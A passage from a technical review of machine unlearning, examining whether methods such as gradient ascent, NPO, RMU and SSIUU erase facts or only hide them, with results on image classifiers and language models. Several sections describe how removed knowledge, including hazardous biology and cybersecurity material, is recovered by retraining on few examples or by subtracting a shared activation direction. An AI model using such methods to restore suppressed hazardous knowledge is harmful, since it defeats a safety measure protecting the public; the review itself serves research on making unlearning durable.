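3. The steepest edits are low-dimensional and act on many texts at once.
4. Once the loss is low enough, or the neurons that carry a fact fall silent, the fact receives no further gradient and stays in the weights.

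Simplicity appears only in the third premise, as a consequence of steepness. If all four premises hold, they explain the preference without a separate tendency toward simple solutions, and "simplicity bias" would only describe the outcome.

The first premise is the most secure, because a forget loss constrains at most one number per token, while the model has billions of weights. The other premises need more care.

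### Does training take the steepest edit first?

For plain gradient descent with small steps, the answer is yes by definition, as long as distance means the ordinary length of the weight change. But many unlearning runs, including those on TOFU, use AdamW. On its first step, AdamW moves every weight by about the same amount and takes only the sign of the change from the gradient. For a single fact with input activation $a$ and output gradient $g$, the gradient for weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$, and

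$$\text{sign}(g_i a_j) = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\text{sign}(a_j).$$

The update is therefore still an outer product, and it still moves the output for every text along a single vector.

The optimizer can change the amount of spillover, however. Suppose the activation for the French question is (3, 1, 0) and the one for the Spanish question is (3, 0, 1). A plain gradient descent step on the French question moves the Spanish output 90% as far as the French one. AdamW in effect replaces (3, 1, 0) with (1, 1, 0), whose dot products with the two activations are 4 and 3, so the Spanish output moves 75% as far. With a forget set of 100 such facts, spillover onto a fact outside the set rises to 99.9% under plain gradient descent but is still 75% on the first AdamW step.

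This example favors AdamW because each part of the activation has its own coordinate. Real networks spread features over many coordinates, so the difference is probably smaller. Still, the strength of the preference for shared edits depends partly on the optimizer.

### Forgetting a class by changing one number

Image classifiers offer the cleanest test of whether the steepest edits are also the simplest. The classifier computes a vector of features $\phi(x)$ from an image $x$ and gives each class $c$ the score

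$$z_c(x) = w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c.$$

The constant $b_c$ raises or lowers the score by the same amount for every image. Researchers call it the bias of the class, but it is unrelated to simplicity bias.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tested how much forgetting can be mimicked by changing this constant. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and subtracted 15 from the constant of one class. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to 0%. Accuracy on the others rose slightly, since the model could no longer mistake their images for the forgotten class. The edit took 0.018 seconds, compared with about 33 minutes for retraining, and adding 15 back would reverse it completely. The method, which they call BiasShift, also reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 0% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes)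 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), and when they removed three classes at once.

Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning methods tend toward this shortcut. When training uses only images from the retained classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the forgotten class's constant is $p_c$, the probability the model gives that class. Since $p_c$ is always positive, every step of gradient descent lowers the constant. The effect seems small in their measurements. The last column of the table gives the distance between the forgotten class's constant and the average of the others, calculated from the stability score in the paper.

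| Method (CIFAR-10, one class) | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Gap between constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.2% | 95.5% | 0.03 |
| BiasShift | 0% | 96.1% | 15 |
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 95.7% | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term (NegGrad+) | 8.1% | 92.2% | 0.14 |
| SCRUB, a distillation method | 0% | 95.7% | 0.64 |

A gap of 0.14 changes the odds of a class by about 15%, too little to explain a fall from 93% to 8%. The largest gap among the trained models, 0.64, changes the odds by a factor of less than two. A lower constant isn't a sign of hiding, because the model trained without the class has one too.

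The gradient explains why training mostly ignores the constant. One step of gradient ascent on a forget image, of size $\eta$, changes the score of its class by

$$\Delta z_c = -\eta\,(1 - p_c)\big(\|\phi(x)\|^2 + 1\big).$$

The first term in the last bracket comes from the weights $w_c$, and the 1 comes from the constant. If the feature vector has length 5, the constant contributes only 1/26, or about 4%, of the change. Changing only the constant is the simplest edit by any count of parameters, and it acts on every input, but it isn't the steepest, and training appears to follow steepness. The steeper edit, which turns $w_c$ away from the class's features, also has the advantage of affecting other classes less.

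Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) observed this turning directly in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. In several unlearned classifiers, the weights of the forgotten class no longer pointed toward its average features, while the weights of the other classes still did. They then trained a new linear classifier (a linear probe) on the frozen features. After unlearning with random labels on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on the forgotten class was 0%, but the probe reached 92.5%, close to the original 94.0%.

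Probes overstate what remains, though. A probe reached 77.4% accuracy on a model retrained without the class, because features learned from other photographs can separate the missing class. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%). With NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10, it reached 67.1%, below the retrained model's 77.4%. Random labels seem to leave the features mostly intact, but gradient ascent may not.

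The comparison with language models is limited. Each class has its own output, whereas the token "Paris" appears in countless sentences that the model should keep. Llama's unembedding also has no bias terms to lower. The nearest equivalent is a constant shift of the hidden states, which must pass through many more layers. The retrained classifier scores 0% on a class it never saw, so 0% is the right target for it, but a language model that had never read about France would still sometimes guess "Paris".

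### When a fact stops receiving a gradient

The fourth premise covers two situations. In the first, the loss shrinks away or training stops, so the changes made by the first edits stay in the weights. The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss fades as the forget text becomes unlikely, the margin loss of Di Gennaro and colleagues drops to zero, and early stopping ends training whatever the loss.

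Gradient ascent (GA) has no such stopping point, but the stored fact might survive anyway. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning makes the circuits (groups of neurons) behind the unwanted behavior dormant, and that backpropagation can't locate dormant circuits to erase them.

A single neuron shows how this could happen. Suppose it computes $m = \text{ReLU}(k \cdot h)$ from the hidden state $h$ and adds $m\,v$ to the residual stream. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that stream, the gradients for the neuron's weights are

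$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = m\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k} = \begin{cases}(g \cdot v)\,h & \text{if } k \cdot h > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a shift in an earlier layer pushes $k \cdot h$ below zero, both gradients become zero. The neuron keeps the weights that produced "Paris", and further unlearning can't change them. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so the gradients become very small instead of exactly zero.

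By the same equations, an attacker's gradient can't reach the silent neuron either, which blocks relearning. Sondej and colleagues use this argument elsewhere in their paper to explain why unlearning works best on the first weight matrix of each MLP block, the one that can turn neurons off. The two claims are compatible if the attacker relearns indirectly, by reversing the shift in the earlier layers, where the gradient is still large. The neuron then becomes active again with its old weights.

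Sondej and colleagues propose dormant circuits only as a hypothesis for why meta-learning makes unlearning harder to reverse. Meta-learning keeps training a copy of the model on the forget set and takes the unlearning gradients from that copy. Sondej and colleagues suggest that this reactivates the dormant circuits, so backpropagation can keep erasing them.

Their separate result on normalization may also bear on the hypothesis. They noticed that the forget gradients shrank late in unlearning, so they divided each gradient by its overall length to keep the update strength constant. They then tried to remove Python skills from Pythia-14M, with 600 unlearning passes followed by 300 relearning passes. The final forget loss was 4.80 without normalization, 8.51 with the best variant, and about 7.6 with the other two. The advantage of normalization is therefore much clearer than the differences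 between variants.

This is at most indirect support for dormant circuits, and Sondej and colleagues don't present it as evidence for them. A gradient can shrink for other reasons, and normalization also makes the late updates larger, which alone could leave the model further from its starting point when relearning begins. The runs also used meta-learning, which should already have reactivated any dormant circuits. The copy may itself cause the shrinkage, because a model that predicts the forget text confidently gives a small cross-entropy gradient.

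Their other results are mixed. Removing normalization or meta-learning from the full method sometimes made no significant difference on Python and biology, and meta-learning didn't help when the target was cruelty to animals. One of the methods they list as failed is more relevant to the hypothesis. They calculated the forget gradient once, on the original model, and kept applying it. At first this worked about as well as meta-learning, which suggests that the original gradient captured something that later gradients miss. It then fell behind, and they suspect the stored gradient had become outdated.

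### Neurons that newly suppress a fact

If unlearning leaves a fact's own neurons alone, other neurons must be holding it back. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for these and called them spurious unlearning neurons. (This is a different group from the one that studied toxicity.) They scored the influence of each neuron on a fact by multiplying its activation $h$ by the gradient of the answer's probability $P$:

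$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

A neuron with a positive score supports the answer, and one with a negative score suppresses it. Their "neurons" include every number in the outputs of the attention matrices as well as those in the feed-forward layers. They compared scores before and after unlearning, and treated a fall in positive influence as erasing and a rise in negative influence as hiding.

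They rank neurons by how much each one changed and add up the changes, for example over the top 100, but don't say how many spurious neurons appear. In Llama-3.2-3B, most methods increased negative influence much more than they reduced positive influence. The new suppression was strongest in the query and key matrices of the attention blocks, which determine what information passes from one token to another.

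The score has a weakness that could produce this pattern without any change in the neurons' roles. If $s$ is the log-odds of the answer, then

$$A = P(1-P)\; h\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial h}.$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.0099 when the model is 99% sure of the answer and 0.21 when it is 30% sure. Unlearning that lowers $P$ from 99% to 30% therefore multiplies every score by about 21, even if each neuron still affects the log-odds as before. The positive influence of supporting neurons would not fall, and the negative influence of suppressing neurons would rise sharply. Yang and colleagues found that positive scores rose along with negative ones, which fits this explanation. The factor could have shrunk instead if the model had started less confident, so the effect depends on the facts tested.

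Their retraining tests don't depend on the score. They unlearned 5% of FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained each model on 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The models scored 0% on the tested questions before retraining.

| Method | Llama-3.2, retrained on forget facts | Qwen-2.5, retrained on forget facts | Llama-3.2, retrained on ordinary instructions |
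|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68.4% | 52.6% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 23.3% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 42.1% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 4.8% | 13.3% |

The researchers tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so scores start at 0% and small recoveries look more meaningful than they are. Each question has three options, so a model that had lost the facts and guessed again would get about a third right. Only the higher figures, such as those for GA and RMU in the first two columns, are good evidence that facts remained. The forget set has only 33 questions, which leaves few to test, so one question can move a score by several points.

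SSIUU, their own method, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

$$L = L_{\text{GD}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I^-} \big(A_i^{\,t-1} - A_i^{\,t}\big)^2.$$

The sum covers the weights with negative influence, and each term compares that influence at two successive steps, so it penalizes building up suppression during training. With plain gradient difference, positive influence fell only in the last layers, but with SSIUU it fell in many parts of the network. The middle layers also looked more like those of a model that didn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues used the hidden states to compare the right answer with a random wrong one. After gradient difference, the right answer won only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, which is so far below chance that an attacker could exploit it by picking the answer that lost. SSIUU raised the figure to about 50%.

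The penalty can be partly evaded, because an increase of $D$ spread evenly over $T$ steps incurs a penalty of only $D^2/T$. Its weight also matters a lot. With a weight ten times smaller, the model was very vulnerable to retraining, and with one ten times larger, it started to lose other facts. On TOFU, SSIUU reduced the overlap with the original answers after retraining on forget facts from 45% to 32%, but after retraining on ordinary instructions it did no better than gradient difference (both 21%). Penalizing suppression seems to make unlearning more durable, but not on every test.

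### Forgetting a bird or its background

Simplicity bias makes a more specific prediction when the forget data contain both an easy cue and a harder one. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with image classifiers. Almost every waterbird in the Waterbirds training set appears in front of water, so a model can classify most images from the background alone. They report that a model trained to forget waterbirds stops using the background instead, an effect they call shortcut unlearning.

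Researchers applied gradient ascent and tracked the loss separately for typical images and for the few waterbirds shown against land backgrounds. The loss on the unusual images rose much higher, then dropped sharply, and accuracy on them improved. A linear probe also became worse at reading the background from the model's features. Both results suggest that training removed the easy cue, the background, first.

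The final scores suggest the opposite. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the training images was 35.0% overall, with a 29.2-point gap between the two groups. Since nearly all the images show waterbirds over water, this implies about 36% accuracy for that group and 7% for waterbirds over land. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the group scores were 45.2% and 1.8%, presumably in the same order. A model that had lost the background cue but still used the bird's features should recognize waterbirds over land much more often than that. The improvement may have been brief, or mainly on the other datasets.

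The GA gradient is another reason the typical images are hard to forget. If the model gives an image's class a probability of 99.9%, the gradient on that class's score has magnitude 0.001. At 60%, the magnitude is 0.4, or 400 times larger. Early steps therefore act mostly on the unusual images, whether or not the model treats the background as a simpler feature.

Kwon and colleagues pick out the forget images whose loss rises most sharply when the weights change slightly, and use them to find the weights that matter most for recognizing the bird itself. They then update those weights differently from the rest. On the balanced test set, this lowered the higher group score from 45.2% to 12.1%. The drop suggests that treating the two sets of weights differently helps, but it doesn't show why the two kinds of image differ.

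### Other explanations

Forget sets often define a topic rather than a set of facts. Texts about hazardous biology, for example, share a subject and vocabulary, and the loss doesn't identify the dangerous sentences. An edit that suppresses the whole subject fits such data, so we don't need a preference for simplicity to explain it. Adaptive RMU mostly failed when the retain texts came from the same sources as the forget texts, which is consistent with this account. But topic can't be the whole explanation, because FaithUn tests the unlearning of separate facts about different celebrities, and GA still left many of those facts recoverable.

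The retain loss could also encourage hiding, because it penalizes changes to weights that other texts need. Yang and colleagues' results suggest it isn't the main cause. More facts came back after GA, which has no retain loss, than after gradient difference, which has one. But GA had also lowered Llama's accuracy on other celebrity questions from 89% to 58%, so some of the recovery may have been the repair of general damage. Sondej and Yang think relearning mostly repairs such damage.

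The choice of learning rate may matter more. Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest rate at which each method still reached the forgetting threshold, and stopped training at that threshold. This protects the model's other abilities but selects for the smallest change that passes the test, so it would probably produce a shallow edit regardless of what a longer run would have done. In Luong and Chen's experiments, changing only the learning rate took NPO from almost no forgetting to far too much.

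Shah and colleagues could rule out a quirk of one optimizer because they kept the features fixed and varied the training. An equivalent experiment for unlearning would keep the forget set fixed, vary the optimizer and learning rate, and measure how much of each weight update lies along directions that the forget texts share. If that share stayed about the same, a general preference for simple edits would be more plausible. If it changed a lot, steepness under a particular optimizer would be the better explanation.

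## What each way leaves in a model's outputs and activations

Unlearning papers usually report how unlikely the forget text has become. Every degenerate solution scores well on this measure, but other measurements on the same text can distinguish them. The table shows what each solution should produce on its own. "Logit scale" is the single factor that best maps the old logits onto the new ones. "Activation difference" is the unlearned model's hidden states minus the original's, collected over many forget texts.

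| Measurement on forget text | Competitors rise | Logits shrink | Logits grow | Activations lengthen | States shift along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the target token | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged, below first | Often falls | Usually falls |
| Top competitors | Old runner-up leads, or many tokens share | Same order | Same order | Similar across texts | Similar across texts |
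| Output entropy | Low with one strong competitor, otherwise high | Rises | Falls | Usually rises | Either |
| Logit scale | About 1 | Below 1 | Above 1 | Below 1 if the added vector reaches the last layer | About 1 |
| Activation norm by layer | Little change | Little change, or growth near the end | Little change | Jumps at one layer and stays high | Little change if the shift is short |
| Dimensions of the activation difference | Many | None or few | None | One if all texts get the same vector | One |
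| Leakage through paraphrase | Likely | The top answer stays the same | The top answer stays the same | Low if the paraphrase triggers the vector | Low if the paraphrase triggers the shift |

One row of the table is rarely enough to tell which way the probability was lowered. In the earlier example, the probability of "Paris" can fall to 1% in three ways. The entropy is 0.06 if "Lyon" rises, 8.6 if only the score for "Paris" falls, and 10.3 if all the logits shrink. The last two entropies are close, but the rank of "Paris" distinguishes those two cases.

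### Entropy and detection

*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* used either RMU or NPO to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from four chat models, then measured each model's next-token distribution after prompts on the forgotten topics.

| Model | Entropy, original | Entropy, RMU | Entropy, NPO | Top probability, original | Top probability, RMU | Top probability, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
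| Zephyr-7B | 1.96 | 3.88 | 0.001 | 62% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.43 | 7.29 | 0.000 | 28% | 15% | 100% |
| Yi-34B | 1.84 | 4.21 | 0.47 | 58% | 34% | 94% |

For the fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO figures are identical to the original model's in every column. This is probably a copying error, since NPO had cut the model's accuracy on biology questions from 80.5% to 39.4%.

RMU made the predictions flatter, which is consistent with smaller logits, including those that a long added vector would cause at the final normalization. NPO put almost all the probability on one token. Larger logits alone would have concentrated probability on the original answer, but the NPO models no longer gave readable answers. Yi wrote strings of reserved placeholder tokens, even when asked an ordinary question about public health, so the ranking of its tokens had changed. This suggests a raised competitor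 or a shared shift.

The same model can look different on different prompts. On general-knowledge questions, NPO raised Yi's entropy from 1.9 to 6.0 and lowered its accuracy from 72.4% to 41.5%.

The researchers also trained two classifiers to tell an unlearned model from its original. One used the models' answers and the other used their normalized last-layer activations. On general-knowledge prompts, where guessing gives 50%, the text classifier was at least 98.9% accurate for NPO on all four models. For RMU, its accuracy ranged from 54% on Zephyr to 96% on Yi. The activation classifier reached at least 98% for both methods.

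NPO leaves garbled text and shifts the last-layer activations along their main direction of variation. RMU visibly shifts activations along their main direction only in the middle layers that training edited. The researchers suggest that its trace in the last layer is a curved, low-dimensional pattern. Their evidence comes from a projection method that is given the labels "original" and "unlearned", so it would tend to separate the two groups even without such a pattern. The main experiments also compare each unlearned model only with its own original, so the classifiers may be detecting any further fine-tuning, not unlearning specifically.

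A simpler detector uses four statistics of the output distribution, including entropy and top probability, to decide whether a prompt concerns the forgotten topic. It was right more than 70% of the time, even though the researchers set its thresholds on a single NPO model.

### Similarity layer by layer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and the Enron emails, then tested how well 19 unlearning methods removed personal details such as email addresses. They compared hidden states before and after unlearning with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

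$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one model's hidden state for one text, minus that model's average state. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of states differ only by rotation and overall size.

Under NPO, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28, where it fell sharply. The unlearned model gave the private detail in 0.5% of answers. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, that rose to 57%, close to the original model's 61% after the same fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the emails reached 13%. Chen and colleagues call this shallow forgetting, because NPO mostly changed the layers near the output.

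RMU changed the states more, with CKA falling to 0.83 at layer 20, and only 18% of the details came back. But Chen and colleagues applied RMU's loss at layer 20 and updated only layers 20 to 27, so the location of the change reflects their set-up. RMU also lowered the score on questions about the news articles from 27.4 to 8.4, so general damage may partly explain why so few details came back.

Chen and colleagues also tried a loss that pulls hidden states back toward those of the model before it saw the emails. Recovery was 48% when the loss started at layer 16, 34% at layer 20 and 49% at layer 24, so starting earlier didn't guarantee deeper forgetting. They found that with the earliest start, the later layers drifted back toward their old states.

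CKA subtracts the average activation, so it can't detect a vector that unlearning adds equally to every text. NPO could have added such a vector at layer 10 and still scored 1 there.

Another result in *PrivUn* does suggest a shared change. Chen and colleagues used NPO to unlearn only a fifth of the email records, but afterward they could retrieve only 0.5% of the records in that fifth and 0.5% of the rest. The drop in a record's probability correlated with the similarity between its gradient and the forget-set gradient, at 0.55 for NPO and 0.73 for GA. Its correlation with the similarity of hidden states was at most 0.36. All the questions followed one template, so a single edit could easily have affected them all.

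Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found a similar change in the later layers using a different measure. They translated TOFU into four languages and used DPO to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse questions about two of TOFU's 200 authors. The cosine similarity between hidden states before and after unlearning stayed high in the early and middle layers and fell only in the later ones. The paper plots this as curves but doesn't give a number for where the fall begins.

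Two other measurements in the same paper suggest an earlier change. In a projection onto the states' two main directions of variation, the states for Chinese questions had already separated by layer 10. The distance between the average states before and after unlearning was also roughly constant across layers. Such a shift can easily leave the cosine close to 1. Adding a perpendicular vector one fifth as long as the hidden state gives a cosine of 0.98, and even unrelated questions have high cosines because their states share a large common part.

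Xiang and colleagues tested whether the shift was hiding the facts by subtracting it while the model was running. They estimated its direction by unlearning a different set of authors and using only English questions, so it contained nothing about the forgotten facts. Subtracting it at three consecutive layers recovered about half of the lost knowledge on Qwen and about 90% on Gemma2-9B. This also worked partly in other languages. Subtracting random vectors of the same size had much less effect.

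These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forget set. The vector they subtracted was also large, at least half as long as the hidden state. The result is still good evidence that much of the change was a shared shift.

The facts also leaked through translation, an extreme form of paraphrase. A model fine-tuned in English scored 93 on the forget questions. Unlearning the English versions lowered the score by 90 points, but unlearning the German versions lowered it by only 17.

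### Patching states from one model into another

Similarity measures can't show whether later layers could still extract the answer from a hidden state. To test this, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, ran the model from before unlearning and, at one layer, replaced its hidden states at the positions that predict the answer. The replacements came from either a model trained without the forget set or the unlearned model.

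Let $r_l$ be the average fall in the answer's log-probability per token when the replacement at layer $l$ comes from the model trained without the forget set, and $u_l$ the fall when it comes from the unlearned model. Their depth score is equivalent to

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \min\big(\max(u_l, 0),\, r_l\big)}{\sum_l r_l},$$

summed over the layers where $r_l$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the knowledgeable model can still read the fact from the unlearned model's states. A score of 1 means that the unlearned states are no more useful than those of a model that never learned it.

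In one example, the answer was "historical fiction", and the unlearned model had been trained with DPO to say "I don't know". At layer 13, $r_l$ was 1.30 and $u_l$ was 0.30, so only 23% of the knowledge there counted as erased. The score over all layers was 0.21. The logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding to a middle-layer state, gave 0.80 on the same scale. Unlearning seems to have changed the state so that the unembedding could no longer recover the answer from it, but the later layers still could.

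Lee and colleagues tested how well the depth score separated 30 models trained with the TOFU forget set from 30 trained without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the depth score reached 0.97, the logit lens 0.93 and CKA 0.65. Their version of CKA compared each model with a retrained one, unlike the version in *PrivUn*, but its low score is still a reason not to treat high CKA as proof that a fact remains.

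The score varied a lot between methods and within a single method. In the configurations that did best on the standard measures, NPO scored 0.62, RMU 0.67 and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" 0.25. The boundary that best separated the two groups of models was 0.77. Raising NPO's learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ added 0.20 to its score, so NPO must change earlier layers, not just the last ones, in at least some models.

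Patching separates early changes from late ones. If unlearning changed only the final normalization weights or the unembedding, the replaced states would be the same as before and the score would be 0, however unlikely the answer had become. But a large shared vector added in a middle layer would raise the score even if the answer were still encoded, because it would stop the intact later layers from using it. This may explain RMU's fairly high score, since Łucki and colleagues undid RMU by removing one direction per layer, although they tested it on hazardous biology instead of TOFU. Subtracting the average activation difference before patching would help separate hiding from erasure. The score is also capped at 1, so a badly damaged model can look perfectly unlearned.

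### Separating the late changes

A change that appears only near the output could come from raised competitors, a different logit scale or a late shift of the hidden states. Neither similarity curves nor patching can tell these apart, but the logits can. Let $z_x$ and $z'_x$ be the logits for forget text $x$ before and after unlearning, each with its own average subtracted. For each text, fit one scale $s_x$ and keep what remains:

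$$z'_x = s_x\, z_x + r_x.$$

If only the scale changed, $r_x$ is zero. If the final hidden state shifted the same way on every text, $r_x$ points in the same direction for all of them. If a different competitor was raised for each fact, $r_x$ is large for "Lyon" on the French question and for "Milan" on the Italian one. A singular value decomposition of the $r_x$, without subtracting their average, gives the largest share of the change that lies along any one direction. It is 100% if the shift is the same on every text, and about 1% if 100 texts have unrelated competitors of similar strength.

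When one word's logit rises on every text, the logits alone don't show whether the cause is a shift in the hidden states or a change in the unembedding. Checking the hidden states would show which it is, because only a shift moves them. Applying the same decomposition to the activation difference at every layer would also show where a shift begins, and recording the length of the hidden states would show whether the activations grew.

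Several changes can occur together, as they do under RMU, so as a last step researchers could reverse them one at a time. They could restore the old scale, subtract the shared direction or reset the competitors' scores, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns each time.

Nobody seems to have done all of this on a single model. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports entropy and top probability but not the target's rank, and its analysis of directions subtracts the average and uses general-knowledge prompts. Xiang and colleagues measured the average shift and reversed it, but for their projections they rescaled the states to equal length, which hides any growth in their length. The change ratios of Xiao and colleagues come closest for activations, but they don't cover the logits.
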